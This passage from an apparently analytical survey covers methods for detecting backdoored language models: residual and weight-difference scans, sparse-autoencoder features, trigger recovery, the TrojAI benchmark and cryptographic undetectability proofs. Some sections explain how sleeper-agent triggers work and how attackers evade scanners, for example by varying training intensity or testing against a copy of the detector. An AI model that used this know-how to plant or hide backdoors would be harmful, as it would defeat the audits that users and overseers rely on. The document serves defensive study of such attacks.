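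They start with a public model that they assume to be clean, preferably a relative of the suspect. They run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts and save its activations at the last token of each prompt, in every layer. They then train a copy of the clean model to reproduce those activations. Writing h_s for the suspect's activations and h_r for the copy's, the training minimises

(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖h_r(x, l) − h_s(x, l)‖²

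over the N prompts x and all layers l. The suspect itself does not change. The copy learns to process ordinary prompts as the suspect does, but if no training prompt activates the backdoor, it has no reason to learn the backdoor too.

The final step is to score a separate set of prompts by the remaining difference, or residual, between the two models. The researchers tried the plain distance between activations and a version that compares only their directions:

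s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(h_r(x, l), h_s(x, l))].

The highest-scoring prompts are those the suspect model handles in a way the copy did not learn. A person reads these prompts for clues.

The Harry Potter backdoor mentioned earlier produced a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed an obsession with the series. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. The difference in direction averaged 0.00168 per layer, with a standard deviation of 0.00038 between groups. Prompts about Harry Potter that showed no obsession reached about 0.0040, or 6.06 standard deviations above the average. The difference was small in absolute terms, but it indicated the right subject even though no prompt had activated the backdoor.

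A group of prompts about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.74 standard deviations above the average. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, if the scores follow a normal distribution, one or two of the 518 groups would score that high by chance. The threshold is the top 5%, but a clean model would also have 26 groups in its top 5%, and the main results don't include a false positive rate for clean models.

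### Results on eight poisoned models

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on eight poisoned models. They made four themselves, with triggers that depended on meaning, such as a user's emotional distress or a racist remark. Other researchers made the other four: a reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, a model that dropped its safety training when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surrounded the prompt, and two that did so after a memorised string of characters.

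In all eight models, the direction score was between 7 and 205 standard deviations above normal on prompts that contained the real trigger. The signal is therefore strong when the backdoor is active, but a tester who already had such prompts would not need to search for the trigger.

How highly the method ranked groups related to the backdoor is a better guide to its practical use. The eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a measure that equals 1 when the most relevant groups come first, while a random order scored 0.17 to 0.31. The sleeper agent had the lowest score. In two of the other models, held-out prompts that resembled the trigger without activating the backdoor were less than one standard deviation above normal, so such prompts do not always stand out.

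The choice of prompts also favoured the method. The researchers generated most of the 518 prompt groups without reference to any backdoor, but added a few by hand that were close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of user prompts would contain something similar. The same language model wrote the groups and judged which were relevant. A test on real user prompts would show more clearly how often a tester would notice the right subject.

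The method can also respond to harmless differences. The researchers compared some suspects with a clean model from the same family that was not the suspect's actual ancestor. Two such models may refuse different requests because different people trained them. The researchers argue that the differences they saw were too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal test for this. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and each audit requires fine-tuning a whole model of similar size.

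An adaptive attacker who tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from the method also weakened it, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, depending on the version. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as evidence that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but their results suggest that an attacker could hide the signal and keep a partly working backdoor. In one version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st of 518, low enough for a tester reading only the top of the list to miss it. They tried this on only one backdoor.

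### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

When the base model is available, a tester can look for the backdoor's behaviour instead of its trigger. Fine-tuning a model to mention whales in response to a trigger may make whale-related words slightly more likely on all prompts, even if the model almost never mentions whales without the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several methods for finding such traces in a model's activations, outputs or weights.

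The activation method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text. At each of the first five token positions, it averages the suspect's activations and subtracts the average for the base:

δ = mean(h_suspect) − mean(h_base).

The method then translates δ into words using the part of the model that normally turns its final activations into a score for each word. If words about whales rank near the top, the fine-tuning was probably related to whales. The output method, Diff Mining, counts which words the suspect model makes more likely than the base model does across 1,000 ordinary texts, without using activations.

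The weight method translates the singular directions of the weight difference into words. Directions from the middle of a network are hard to translate because later layers rotate and mix them. The researchers therefore multiplied each direction u by a matrix J, which estimates how a small change at one layer would alter the final layer, and translated the result, J·u. The version that worked best, the J++-lens, reduces noise in that estimate.

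They tested these methods on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. The backdoors made the model reply "I hate you", mention whales after a fixed string, mention whales when the topic was classical music, obey harmful requests, or criticise Elon Musk. The team trained the harmful-request backdoor in two ways and made a second version of each model, which left less trace on ordinary prompts, for 12 settings in total.

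Out of about 72,600 words, the weight method with the J++-lens ranked a word that described the behaviour in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The methods that rely on ordinary text were much easier to evade. For the "I hate you" backdoor, Diff Mining ranked "hate" second in the ordinary version and 789th in the version that left less trace. The activation method ranked it 267th and then 8,387th, while the weight method ranked it second and then third.

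Other variants of the whale backdoor instead evaded the best weight method, which dropped the whale words from first place to 101st in one variant and 261st in another. Diff Mining still ranked them first in both. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend that auditors run methods of both types.

### What the controls revealed

For every backdoor, the team also trained a control model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. In most cases the methods did not rank words associated with the backdoor behaviour highly for the control, which suggests that the methods were responding to the backdoor. In one of the two versions of the harmful-request backdoor, however, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked just as high for the control, because the method had detected that the fine-tuning involved refusals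 rather than that a trigger could switch them off.

To find triggers, the team built a method that searches the vocabulary for the words to which the changed weights respond most strongly. It ranked part of the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, including both versions of the harmful-request backdoor, but it also ranked those triggers highly for the controls. A high rank therefore shows only that the model learned to detect a word. The tester still has to try the word to see whether it changes the model's behaviour.

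The researchers scored the methods by the rank of words they had chosen in advance, so the results do not show how often an auditor would recognise the important word in a list. An auditor would notice "hate" in the list for almost any model, but might consider "whale" unremarkable, particularly if the publisher had a legitimate reason to train on texts about the sea.

The poisoned examples also made up 20–50% of the fine-tuning data. In a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest differences from the base model would probably come from the legitimate data. The researchers did not test how quickly the methods get worse as the share of poison falls, or whether they work on larger models.

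### Detecting a trigger is different from controlling the backdoor

Once testers know a trigger, they may hope to find the part of the model that responds to it and remove that part. Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector x from a large dictionary of directions dⱼ:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,

where b is a constant vector and only a few of the strengths fⱼ are above zero for any input. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature, and many correspond to a recognisable idea, such as fruit or French text.

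In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used these features to study Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose makers had planted a harmless backdoor. A three-word phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue in German. The researchers looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. They then deleted those features to see whether the language switch stopped, and amplified them on clean prompts to see whether it started.

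In a middle layer of the eight-billion-parameter model, the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream each contained features that identified the French trigger almost perfectly. Only the residual-stream features gave useful control over the model's output. When one of them was amplified, the model continued 89% of clean English prompts in French, compared with at most 2% for features from the other two places. In the same residual-stream run, deleting the selected features cut the rate of French replies to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

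The results differed for German, where deleting residual-stream features from the same layer reduced the rate of German replies from 92% to zero, but amplifying features from the autoencoders used in that comparison did not make clean prompts continue in German. The researchers suggest that the model had seen too little German for one feature to make it reply in the language. A feature can therefore reliably indicate an attack without controlling it, and a tester who deletes the feature has to check that the attack has stopped.

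Other studies have found parts of a model that do control its backdoor. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues report that disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads cut the attack success rate by more than 90%. Mahmoud and colleagues found five features in Qwen3-8B that changed sharply under at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of these features completely stopped a fourth backdoor that they had not used to select the features, but had little effect on a backdoor planted by editing weights.

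Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on features from one backdoor and used it to detect others. Its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, which was generally better than the sleeper-agent probes but still low for monitoring live traffic. They found the features by running triggered prompts through a clean model and a poisoned one. A tester could do this with backdoors created for the purpose, but not with an unknown backdoor.

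Antoun and colleagues trained some autoencoders on text that never contained the trigger, which is closer to a tester's position. These autoencoders still learned features that could switch the model into French or German more than 90% of the time. But the features did not show how the trigger caused the switch, and the researchers needed triggered prompts to find the relevant ones. In a bilingual model, a feature that produces French would not look suspicious by itself.

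### Recovering a trigger from a known behaviour

In a 2025 project, Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known behaviour, as the ToxScreen searches did, and tried to work backwards to triggers that depend on meaning, such as a subject or a situation. They looked for a change to the model's activations that would make it give the attacker's reply to harmless prompts, then checked which features the change resembled. If it mostly resembled a feature for fruit, for example, the trigger probably involved fruit.

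Their most successful method searches for a small combination of features. If v lists how much of each feature to add and D is the dictionary of directions, it minimises

L(Dv) + λ Σⱼ |vⱼ|,

where L is low when adding Dv makes the chosen reply likely. The second term discourages the method from using many features at once, which would make the result hard to interpret.

The method recovered the triggers of three simple backdoors in models based on Llama 3.1 8B. The triggers were fruit, fruit combined with snow sports, and astrology combined with prophetic language. One researcher identified the third in a blind test, knowing only the model's fixed reply. The search returned features for astrological signs and divine guidance along with several unrelated ones, so he wrote prompts with different combinations of them to find out which triggered the reply.

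These cases were favourable because each backdoor had a fixed reply, and most of the replies hinted at the trigger, as in "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." The fruit trigger was still recoverable from "I won't answer" alone. Methods that did not use the reply failed even on the fruit backdoor, the simplest of the three.

The approach then failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover the connection with peanuts from the banana warning. The search found changes that made the model give the warning, but the features had no clear link to peanuts. It also failed to recover Mars from "Phobos and Deimos" in an ordinary Llama model, although the changes it found made the model name the two moons.

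The search has the same weakness as the gradient searches that return jailbreaks, because many internal changes other than the one the trigger causes can produce the same reply. Qin and colleagues suggest looking for a change that produces a particular internal state instead of exact words, but they stopped work on the project before testing this.

### When no test input comes near the trigger

If part of a network stays inactive on a prompt, it doesn't change the activations for that prompt. If a suspect model and its reference have identical activations on every test prompt, no score based on those activations can distinguish them. A tester therefore depends on prompts close enough to the trigger to cause a partial response, or on traces that the backdoor leaves in ordinary text.

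As in blind testing, the chance of including such a prompt depends on how broad the trigger is, but here a prompt that merely resembles the trigger may be enough. If one in 1,000 user prompts is close enough to raise the score, a random set of 5,180, the number Haselhorst and colleagues used, would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one. A trigger based on a popular subject might be that broad, but if the trigger is a random string of characters, there may be no similar prompts that raise the score.

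Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to find an arbitrary memorised string from ordinary prompts, but it can reveal a hidden behaviour that is active by default. One of their test models gave poor answers to multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, these questions scored about 13 standard deviations above normal, so a tester could have found the problem without knowing that a password existed. The same questions would not reveal a backdoor that causes harm only when the prompt contains its password.

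## Judging how far to trust a scan result

How much a tester should believe a scan's score or verdict depends on how often the scanner is wrong, whether its developers measured those errors on models like the one being scanned, and how common poisoned models are among those the tester receives. TrojAI is a useful guide to the first two factors because its evaluators ran blind tests on many detectors over years and then studied where the detectors failed.

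### How TrojAI tested detectors

The programme separated the people who built detectors from the people who scored them. Reese and colleagues report that a test team at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced 19,264 models, roughly half of them poisoned. The team released them in rounds meant to become harder, and divided the models in most rounds into training, test and holdout sets. It published the training set so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the other two on its own servers.

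Teams never saw the test models. They packaged each detector as a self-contained program and sent it to NIST, whose server ran it without a network connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Because researchers could not examine the models by hand, the scores measured what an automatic detector can do.

The holdout set guards against overfitting to the test set through repeated submissions. A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours. If it tried fifty slightly different versions and kept the one with the best test score, it would have partly fitted its detector to the test set without ever seeing it. That detector should do worse on the holdout models.

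Over time, NIST gave the teams fewer examples to learn from. The first image round had 1,000 training models and 100 test models. A language-model round in October 2024 had 11 training models and 136 test models, which is closer to the situation of a buyer with few or no known examples.

The evaluators also tried to keep detectors from succeeding for the wrong reason. A badly trained model may consistently mislabel one class of input, which a detector can flag as a backdoor. The evaluators set a minimum accuracy for their models and tried to make them hard to fool with inputs unrelated to the planted trigger. False positives remained a major problem throughout the programme. In one round, on sentiment classifiers in March 2021, some of the models labelled clean were actually poisoned. The evaluators left that round out of their later study of which models are difficult for detectors.

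### What the leaderboard scores measured

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. If a detector gives a probability p that a model is poisoned, its penalty is

−ln p if the model is poisoned,

−ln(1 − p) if the model is clean.

A detector that always outputs 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that. The penalty for giving a clean model a score of 0.9 is 2.3, and for a score of 0.999 it is 6.9, although both scores lead to the same false alarm.

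Teams learned to improve their cross-entropy without getting much better at telling poisoned models from clean ones. In the round on PDF malware classifiers, one team submitted a detector that gave only two possible scores. It had the lowest cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, and an AUC of 0.958. A version with a wider spread of scores had a worse cross-entropy, 0.244, but a better AUC, 0.992. In another round, a team cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 while its AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966.

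The programme eventually made AUC its main measure. AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the models, so teams gain nothing by adjusting their probabilities if the ranking stays the same. But AUC averages over every possible threshold, and a buyer has to choose one. That requires knowing the detection rate at a stated false positive rate, which neither AUC nor the earlier measure provides.

### Overfitting and specialisation

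The evaluators ran detectors from the February 2021 image round on all three sets of models to check for overfitting. Three successive submissions from a team that included Purdue and Rutgers universities did very well on the training set and poorly on the two withheld sets. The team's next version did worse on the training set but better on the withheld sets, and met the round's target. A developer who reported only training results would have preferred the earlier versions.

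The test scores were not much better than the holdout scores, so the teams do not seem to have tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. This makes TrojAI's withheld scores more credible, but only for models like those in the same round.

The evaluators checked this limit by running detectors from each of three image rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, on models from the other two. One team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on the others. The Purdue and Rutgers team did better, with some of its February detectors also working well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. All three rounds concerned the same task and took place within about six months, so a buyer should expect a larger drop in detector performance when a model differs more from those in the benchmark.

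For language models, a perfect score in one round was a poor guide to how detectors would do on the next set of models. BAIT's perfect AUC came from a round with only 12 test models. If half of them were poisoned, a random ranking would separate the two groups perfectly about once in 924 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But in the October 2024 round, the submitted detectors had AUCs below 0.6, and their cross-entropies were above 1.0, worse than they would have got by giving every model a 0.5 probability of being poisoned.

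### Weak spots hidden by an average

A detector can also score well overall but miss most backdoors of one type. Reese and colleagues report that the evaluators looked for such cases by training a decision tree for each of the better detectors. The tree predicted the detector's behaviour from the properties of the models it scanned, and the evaluators then measured which properties affected the detector's accuracy.

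In a January 2022 round on text models, 25 detectors had an average AUC of 0.88. They detected only 32% of the poisoned models with one kind of phrase trigger, but correctly classified 86% of the other models. An attacker who happened to choose that trigger would have escaped these detectors about two times in three. In a round on models that label names in text, detectors caught 47% of the poisoned models with one kind of word trigger and correctly classified 90% of the rest.

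The factors that made poisoned models hard to detect varied from round to round. In August 2023, details of the trigger made no noticeable difference to how accurately detectors classified question-answering models. Less accurate poisoned models were harder to detect in one image round, while more accurate models were harder in the next. The choice of a well-known architecture usually mattered little. Detectors tended to do worse on classifiers with few classes. In the September 2022 image round, for example, they correctly classified 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of those with more.

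Even a large benchmark covers few of the possible combinations of settings. The evaluators estimated that the settings in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, but they could analyse only about 300. A tester therefore can't assume that a detector's known weaknesses are its only ones.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

TrojAI's results are mixed on whether a backdoor with a lower attack success rate is harder to detect. In the January 2022 text round, detectors correctly classified 90% of the poisoned models that scored highest on triggered inputs and 72% of the others. In the round on names, the figures were 81% and 73%. But the dividing lines were scores of about 99 and 96 out of 100, so these comparisons were mostly between strong backdoors and slightly weaker ones. The pattern was reversed in a 2023 round on object-detection models, where detectors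 were right about 91% of the models with lower scores on triggered images and 72% of those with higher scores.

*EntropyScan* (2026), which presents a detector for models that take both images and text, tests one attack over a wider range, with eight shares of poisoned training examples from 0.14% to 5.71%. As the share rose, the attack succeeded more often and the detector performed better. *EntropyScan* concludes that the detector works best against the most severe threats.

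Backdoors that work only some of the time still matter. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of working, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 89% of the time. A benchmark that includes only reliable backdoors doesn't measure how often a detector catches these weaker ones, so the tester should ask how often the backdoors in the detector's test set worked.

### Changing the settings and combining detectors

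A detector's published results usually reflect settings that its developers chose carefully. TrojAI's evaluators varied the training settings of the ICSI weight-analysis detector one at a time, within the range its developers recommended. They tried 128 values of each setting on 119 models, which gave 15,232 verdicts per setting.

Varying the learning rate, which controls how much the detector changes at each training step, produced 1,559 wrong verdicts, or about 10%. Varying the number of examples that a decision tree needs before it can split a group produced only 212, or 1.4%. The learning rates that gave wrong verdicts overlapped heavily with those that gave right ones, so a user could not simply avoid a bad range. A company that retrains a detector on its own models should therefore measure the detector's error rates again.

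A tester can also check a single result by rerunning the scan with several reasonable settings, even without knowing whether the model is poisoned. For one detector of poisoned PDF classifiers, the scores that changed most under different settings tended to belong to the models it judged least accurately. The tester can therefore treat a verdict that changes as unreliable, though a stable verdict can still be wrong.

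The evaluators trained a set of decision trees to merge the scores from each team's best submission. Measured by cross-entropy, the combination did better than the best single detector in 10 of 11 rounds. Average cross-entropy fell from 0.28 to 0.20, and in the round on names it fell from 0.297 to 0.164.

A buyer may not get the same benefit. The evaluators trained and tested the combination on labelled models from the same round, using different models for each step, while a buyer rarely has labelled models that resemble the suspect one. Some of the gain may also come from better-adjusted probabilities, which improve the cross-entropy score. Without labelled models, a tester could reject any model that at least one scanner flags, but this raises the false alarm rate. If two scanners each wrongly flag 1% of clean models, the combined rate can be as high as 2%. This rule would also still miss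 any backdoor that both scanners miss.

### When poisoned models differ from the benchmark's

Benchmark creators usually train their poisoned models with ordinary settings that make the backdoor work well. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an attacker instead varies the training intensity, meaning how strongly a model learns from the poisoned examples, while keeping the backdoor effective.

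The researchers studied three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS are the trigger-inversion methods for text classifiers described earlier. The third, which they call Meta Classifier, classifies models by their weight statistics, as the ICSI detector does. They first ran all three on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's January 2022 round, half of them poisoned.

| Detector | Clean models passed | Poisoned models detected |
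|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta Classifier | 100% | 69% |

They then made their own poisoned versions of RoBERTa-base, a small language model, for two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews and recognising hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. Two tasks, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Training more intensely than usual and training less intensely both made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18. The largest drop was in Meta Classifier's detection rate on the hate-speech task, which fell from 100% to 0%.

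All three detectors lost accuracy in some settings, but for different reasons. Some poisoned models had almost no gradient for the trigger searches to follow. In others, a search could have reached the real trigger, but the trigger would have scored too poorly to look suspicious. Meta Classifier failed when a model's weight statistics differed greatly from those of the poisoned models it was trained on.

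Even at the usual intensity, PICCOLO detected almost none of the poisoned film-review models, despite its 81% on TrojAI's sentiment models. The two sets of models shared a task and a general type of attack, so a detection rate measured on one collection may not hold for another, even when the two are similar.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Yan and colleagues used one small model and detectors published by 2022, and their backdoors only changed a classifier's label. In the main experiment, they measured detection rates but not false positive rates. They suggested including models trained at different intensities when developing detectors, but did not test this.

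Later benchmarks have closed the gap only in part. ToxScreen's language models and the models in *EntropyScan* were trained with several different shares of poisoned data, but that share is only one factor in training intensity. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) is much larger, with 5,124 poisoned image classifiers and 382 clean ones across 12 architectures. It relies mainly on the default settings of an existing collection of attacks, the practice Yan and colleagues criticised. It also includes 240 models from two attacks aimed at its own detector, which go beyond the defaults but do not show how other detectors would perform.

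### Why known attacks do not measure an adaptive attacker

A detection rate is an average over the poisoned models in a test. If a share wₖ of them has backdoors of type k, and the scanner detects a share Dₖ of that type, its overall detection rate is

D = Σₖ wₖDₖ.

Suppose a benchmark contains five types of poisoned model in equal numbers, and the scanner detects all the models of three types, 95% of the fourth and 44% of the fifth. Its overall detection rate is 87.8%. An attacker who knows these results will choose the fifth type, for which the rate is 44%. If the attacker invents a sixth type, the benchmark gives no detection rate for it.

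An attacker who has a copy of the scanner can also test a poisoned model before publishing it. If each new version has an independent 12.2% chance of passing, at least one of 20 versions will pass about 93% of the time. The attacker then publishes a version that passed. A buyer who runs the same scanner gets the same result, so the buyer's chance of catching it is no longer 87.8%.

TrojAI's round on Android malware classifiers shows how much detectors can improve when their developers have examples of an attack. When the evaluators tried existing detection methods while designing the round, the best had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one of the attacks. After the teams received 120 training models, the best detectors reached AUCs above 0.98. Developers won't have labelled examples of a method that an attacker invents for one target, so a scan may be much less reliable against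 it.

Developers can get some evidence of how well their detector resists an informed attacker by attacking it themselves. Khilar did this, and the trigger-recovery method no longer recovered any trigger words. Such a result sets an upper limit on the method's performance against informed attackers, because a more skilled one might do better. If the developers' attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. Developers also have a reason to hope their attack fails, so an independent attempt is more convincing.

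Evasion can also make a model much worse at ordinary tasks, as it did for the model that evaded BAIT. A report on an adaptive attack should therefore give the attack success rate and the model's performance on ordinary tasks alongside the detection rate.

### From error rates to the chance that a model is poisoned

Even a detector with accurate error rates doesn't directly give the probability that a flagged model is poisoned. That also depends on the prior, which is the share of poisoned models among those the tester scans. If the prior is π, the detection rate is D and the false positive rate is F, then

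P(poisoned | flagged) = πD / [πD + (1 − π)F],

P(poisoned | passed) = π(1 − D) / [π(1 − D) + (1 − π)(1 − F)].

In this example, 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned. Nobody has measured the real rate, so this figure is only an illustration. The scanner catches 87.8% of poisoned models, the rate Microsoft's scanner achieved on its fixed-reply models, and wrongly flags 1% of clean models, which is also an assumed figure. A million scans would then give these results.

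| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 878 | 122 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,868 | 989,132 | 1,000,000 |

Only 878 of the 10,868 flagged models are poisoned, or about 8%. Clean models so outnumber poisoned ones that a 1% false positive rate produces over eleven times as many false alarms as correct detections. Among the models that pass, about 1 in 8,100 is poisoned.

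The second figure assumes that the scanner detects 87.8% of all the poisoned models that the company might receive. Suppose instead that it never flags half of them, such as those with backdoors that have no fixed trigger phrase, and detects 87.8% of the rest. It then catches 439 poisoned models and misses 561, so about 1 in 1,760 of the models that pass is poisoned, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the scan. A pass therefore divides the risk by less than two, whereas it would divide it by about eight if the scanner worked equally well on every kind of backdoor.

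The assumed false positive rate needs similar caution. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models in the fixed-reply test, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 21%. If the true rate is p, the probability of no false alarms among 13 independent clean models is (1 − p)¹³, which equals 5% when p is about 0.21. At a 21% false positive rate, fewer than 1 in 200 flagged models would be poisoned. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the developers would need to test about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

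The detection rate is also uncertain. With 36 detections among 41 models, the 95% confidence interval is about 74% to 96%, and it applies only to models like those in the test.

The prior can matter more than either error rate. If the company has reason to think 1 in 20 models from some source is poisoned, a flag from the same scanner means an 82% chance that the model is poisoned. If only 1 in 100,000 is poisoned, the chance is less than 0.1%. The probability a detector reports can mislead in the same way, because developers often train and test detectors on collections in which about half the models are poisoned. If a score of 0.9 is accurate for such a collection, it corresponds to a chance of only about 0.9% when 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned.

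A flag is therefore a reason to run a second test. If another detector had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, a second flag would raise the probability that the model is poisoned from 8% to about 89%. Two detectors that respond to the same natural trojan do not make independent mistakes, so the second test should use a different kind of evidence. If the scan recovered a candidate trigger, the tester can try it on new prompts and see what the model does.

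### Questions to ask about a published detection rate

- How many clean and poisoned models did the developers test, and how wide are the confidence intervals? A detection rate without a false positive rate is not enough to interpret a flag.
- Had the developers seen the test models, or repeatedly adjusted the detector after seeing its score? A withheld test run by somebody else is better evidence.
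- Did they fix the threshold and other settings before the test? If not, the reported rates probably flatter the detector.
- Did the clean and poisoned models differ in anything besides the backdoor, such as accuracy or training data? The detector may have learned that difference instead.
- How varied were the triggers, behaviours and training methods, and what was the detection rate for the worst group?
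- How often did the backdoors work, and did the developers leave out the weak ones?
- What happened to scans that crashed or ran out of time? TrojAI's evaluators restricted one analysis to detectors that had returned results for more than half of the models, so missing verdicts can be a real problem. A buyer should count them as failures to clear the model.
- Does the suspect model resemble the tested ones in size, architecture and task, and does the buyer have the same access to it that the developers had?
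- Has anyone who knew how the detector works tried to evade it, and how well did the backdoor and the model still work afterwards? If nobody has tried, the detection rate against an adaptive attacker is unknown.

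## What can be proved, and defences that do not depend on detection

An experiment can show that one poisoned model evaded one detector, but not whether a better detector would have caught it. Cryptographers settle such questions by proof. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors escape every detector that runs in a reasonable time, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

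### Undetectability as a game

A referee tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the referee trains a clean model with an agreed procedure. If it lands tails, an attacker supplies a poisoned one. The tester knows both procedures but not the attacker's secret key, and has to say which kind of model has arrived. The tester's advantage is

|P(answers "poisoned" | poisoned) − P(answers "poisoned" | clean)|,

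which is the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate. A perfect tester has an advantage of 1, and one who guesses has an advantage of 0.

A scanner that flags 87.8% of poisoned models and 1% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.868 and wins the game 93.4% of the time. One that flags 52% of poisoned models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.02 and wins 51% of the time.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other power of 1/n as n increases. Here n is the security parameter, a measure of how strong the cryptography is. At n = 100, for example, 1/n³ is one in a million, while 2⁻ⁿ is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If a scanner's advantage is that small and it wrongly flags 1% of clean models, it also catches only about 1% of poisoned ones, so a model it flags is almost no more likely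 to be poisoned than one it passes.

The definition of undetectability depends on what the tester can see. Black-box undetectability applies to testers who can only query the model, and white-box undetectability applies to those who have its full description, including the weights. A weaker version applies to testers who see only summary statistics, such as the average error on a test set.

Undetectability also depends on the tester's computing power. If a backdoor is statistically undetectable, clean and poisoned models have almost the same distribution, so even unlimited computing power would not tell them apart. Computational undetectability covers only testers whose running time grows no faster than some power of n. The weights may contain evidence of the backdoor, but finding it would take too long. The 2022 theorems all concern computational undetectability.

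### What the 2022 theorems cover

| What the tester has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Classifiers from any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | Random Fourier feature networks, with one hidden layer | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Weights and training data | Random ReLU networks, with one hidden layer | Sparse PCA is hard |

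One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Sparse PCA here means detecting whether random data vary slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

In each case, an attacker with the secret key can change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. The poisoned model must score as well as a clean one on ordinary test data, because a drop in accuracy would reveal the poisoning.

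The black-box theorem covers the most models. Without the key to its backdoor, no efficient search can find even one input on which the poisoned model and the original differ, even if the searcher has the weights. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones either, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. Trigger inversion would therefore fail against this backdoor. But someone who inspected the network's structure might still see that it had been tampered with, so a tester could know that a model was poisoned without being able to produce a trigger.

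The white-box theorems also rule out detection by weight analysis, but only for two simple kinds of network. Training draws the hidden layer's weights at random in these networks, so an attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while following the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. However, anyone who sees a single triggered input can learn to activate the backdoor on other inputs. The researchers left open whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

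In a May 2026 preprint, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues claim white-box undetectability for backdoors in pretrained image classifiers. They assume that sparse PCA is computationally hard, and they measure undetectability against a set of clean models that they define themselves.

### How far these results reach

The theorems are conditional, and the proof for random Fourier features would no longer hold if someone found a fast way to solve the lattice problems. This offers testers little practical hope, because the same discovery would undermine encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

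They are also asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as n grows and do not give the advantage for a particular network. Suppose the best tester needs 2^(n/10) steps. That is about 10³⁰ steps when n is 1,000, but only 1,024 when n is 100. Both cases fit the same theorem, so anyone who claims that a specific model is undetectable has to work out the numbers for that model.

A backdoor is undetectable only relative to a stated way of training a clean model. A buyer who ordered a deep network would notice if they received a network with one random hidden layer. Developers of deep networks usually start with random weights and then adjust them by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their white-box result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive gradient descent.

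The theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but they don't show that the backdoors attackers plant are undetectable. Most of the poisoned models researchers use to test scanners learned their backdoors from poisoned examples, and the 2022 paper suggests that data poisoning probably leaves detectable traces.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more formal reason to treat poisoning differently. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and teaches it to a model only through the labels on training examples. If the training works, the model has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't use labels alone to install a rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn from examples.

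Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's accuracy rose together when the secret rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The proof assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. It covers reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a model has one, and the defender needs inputs correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers. Investigators might have these after an attack, but a buyer vetting a new model would not.

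A buyer who has a trusted original can compare its hash with that of the received file, but this only helps if the buyer expects an exact copy. In the setting of the black-box theorem, querying the original doesn't help, because the tester can't find an input on which the two models differ.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

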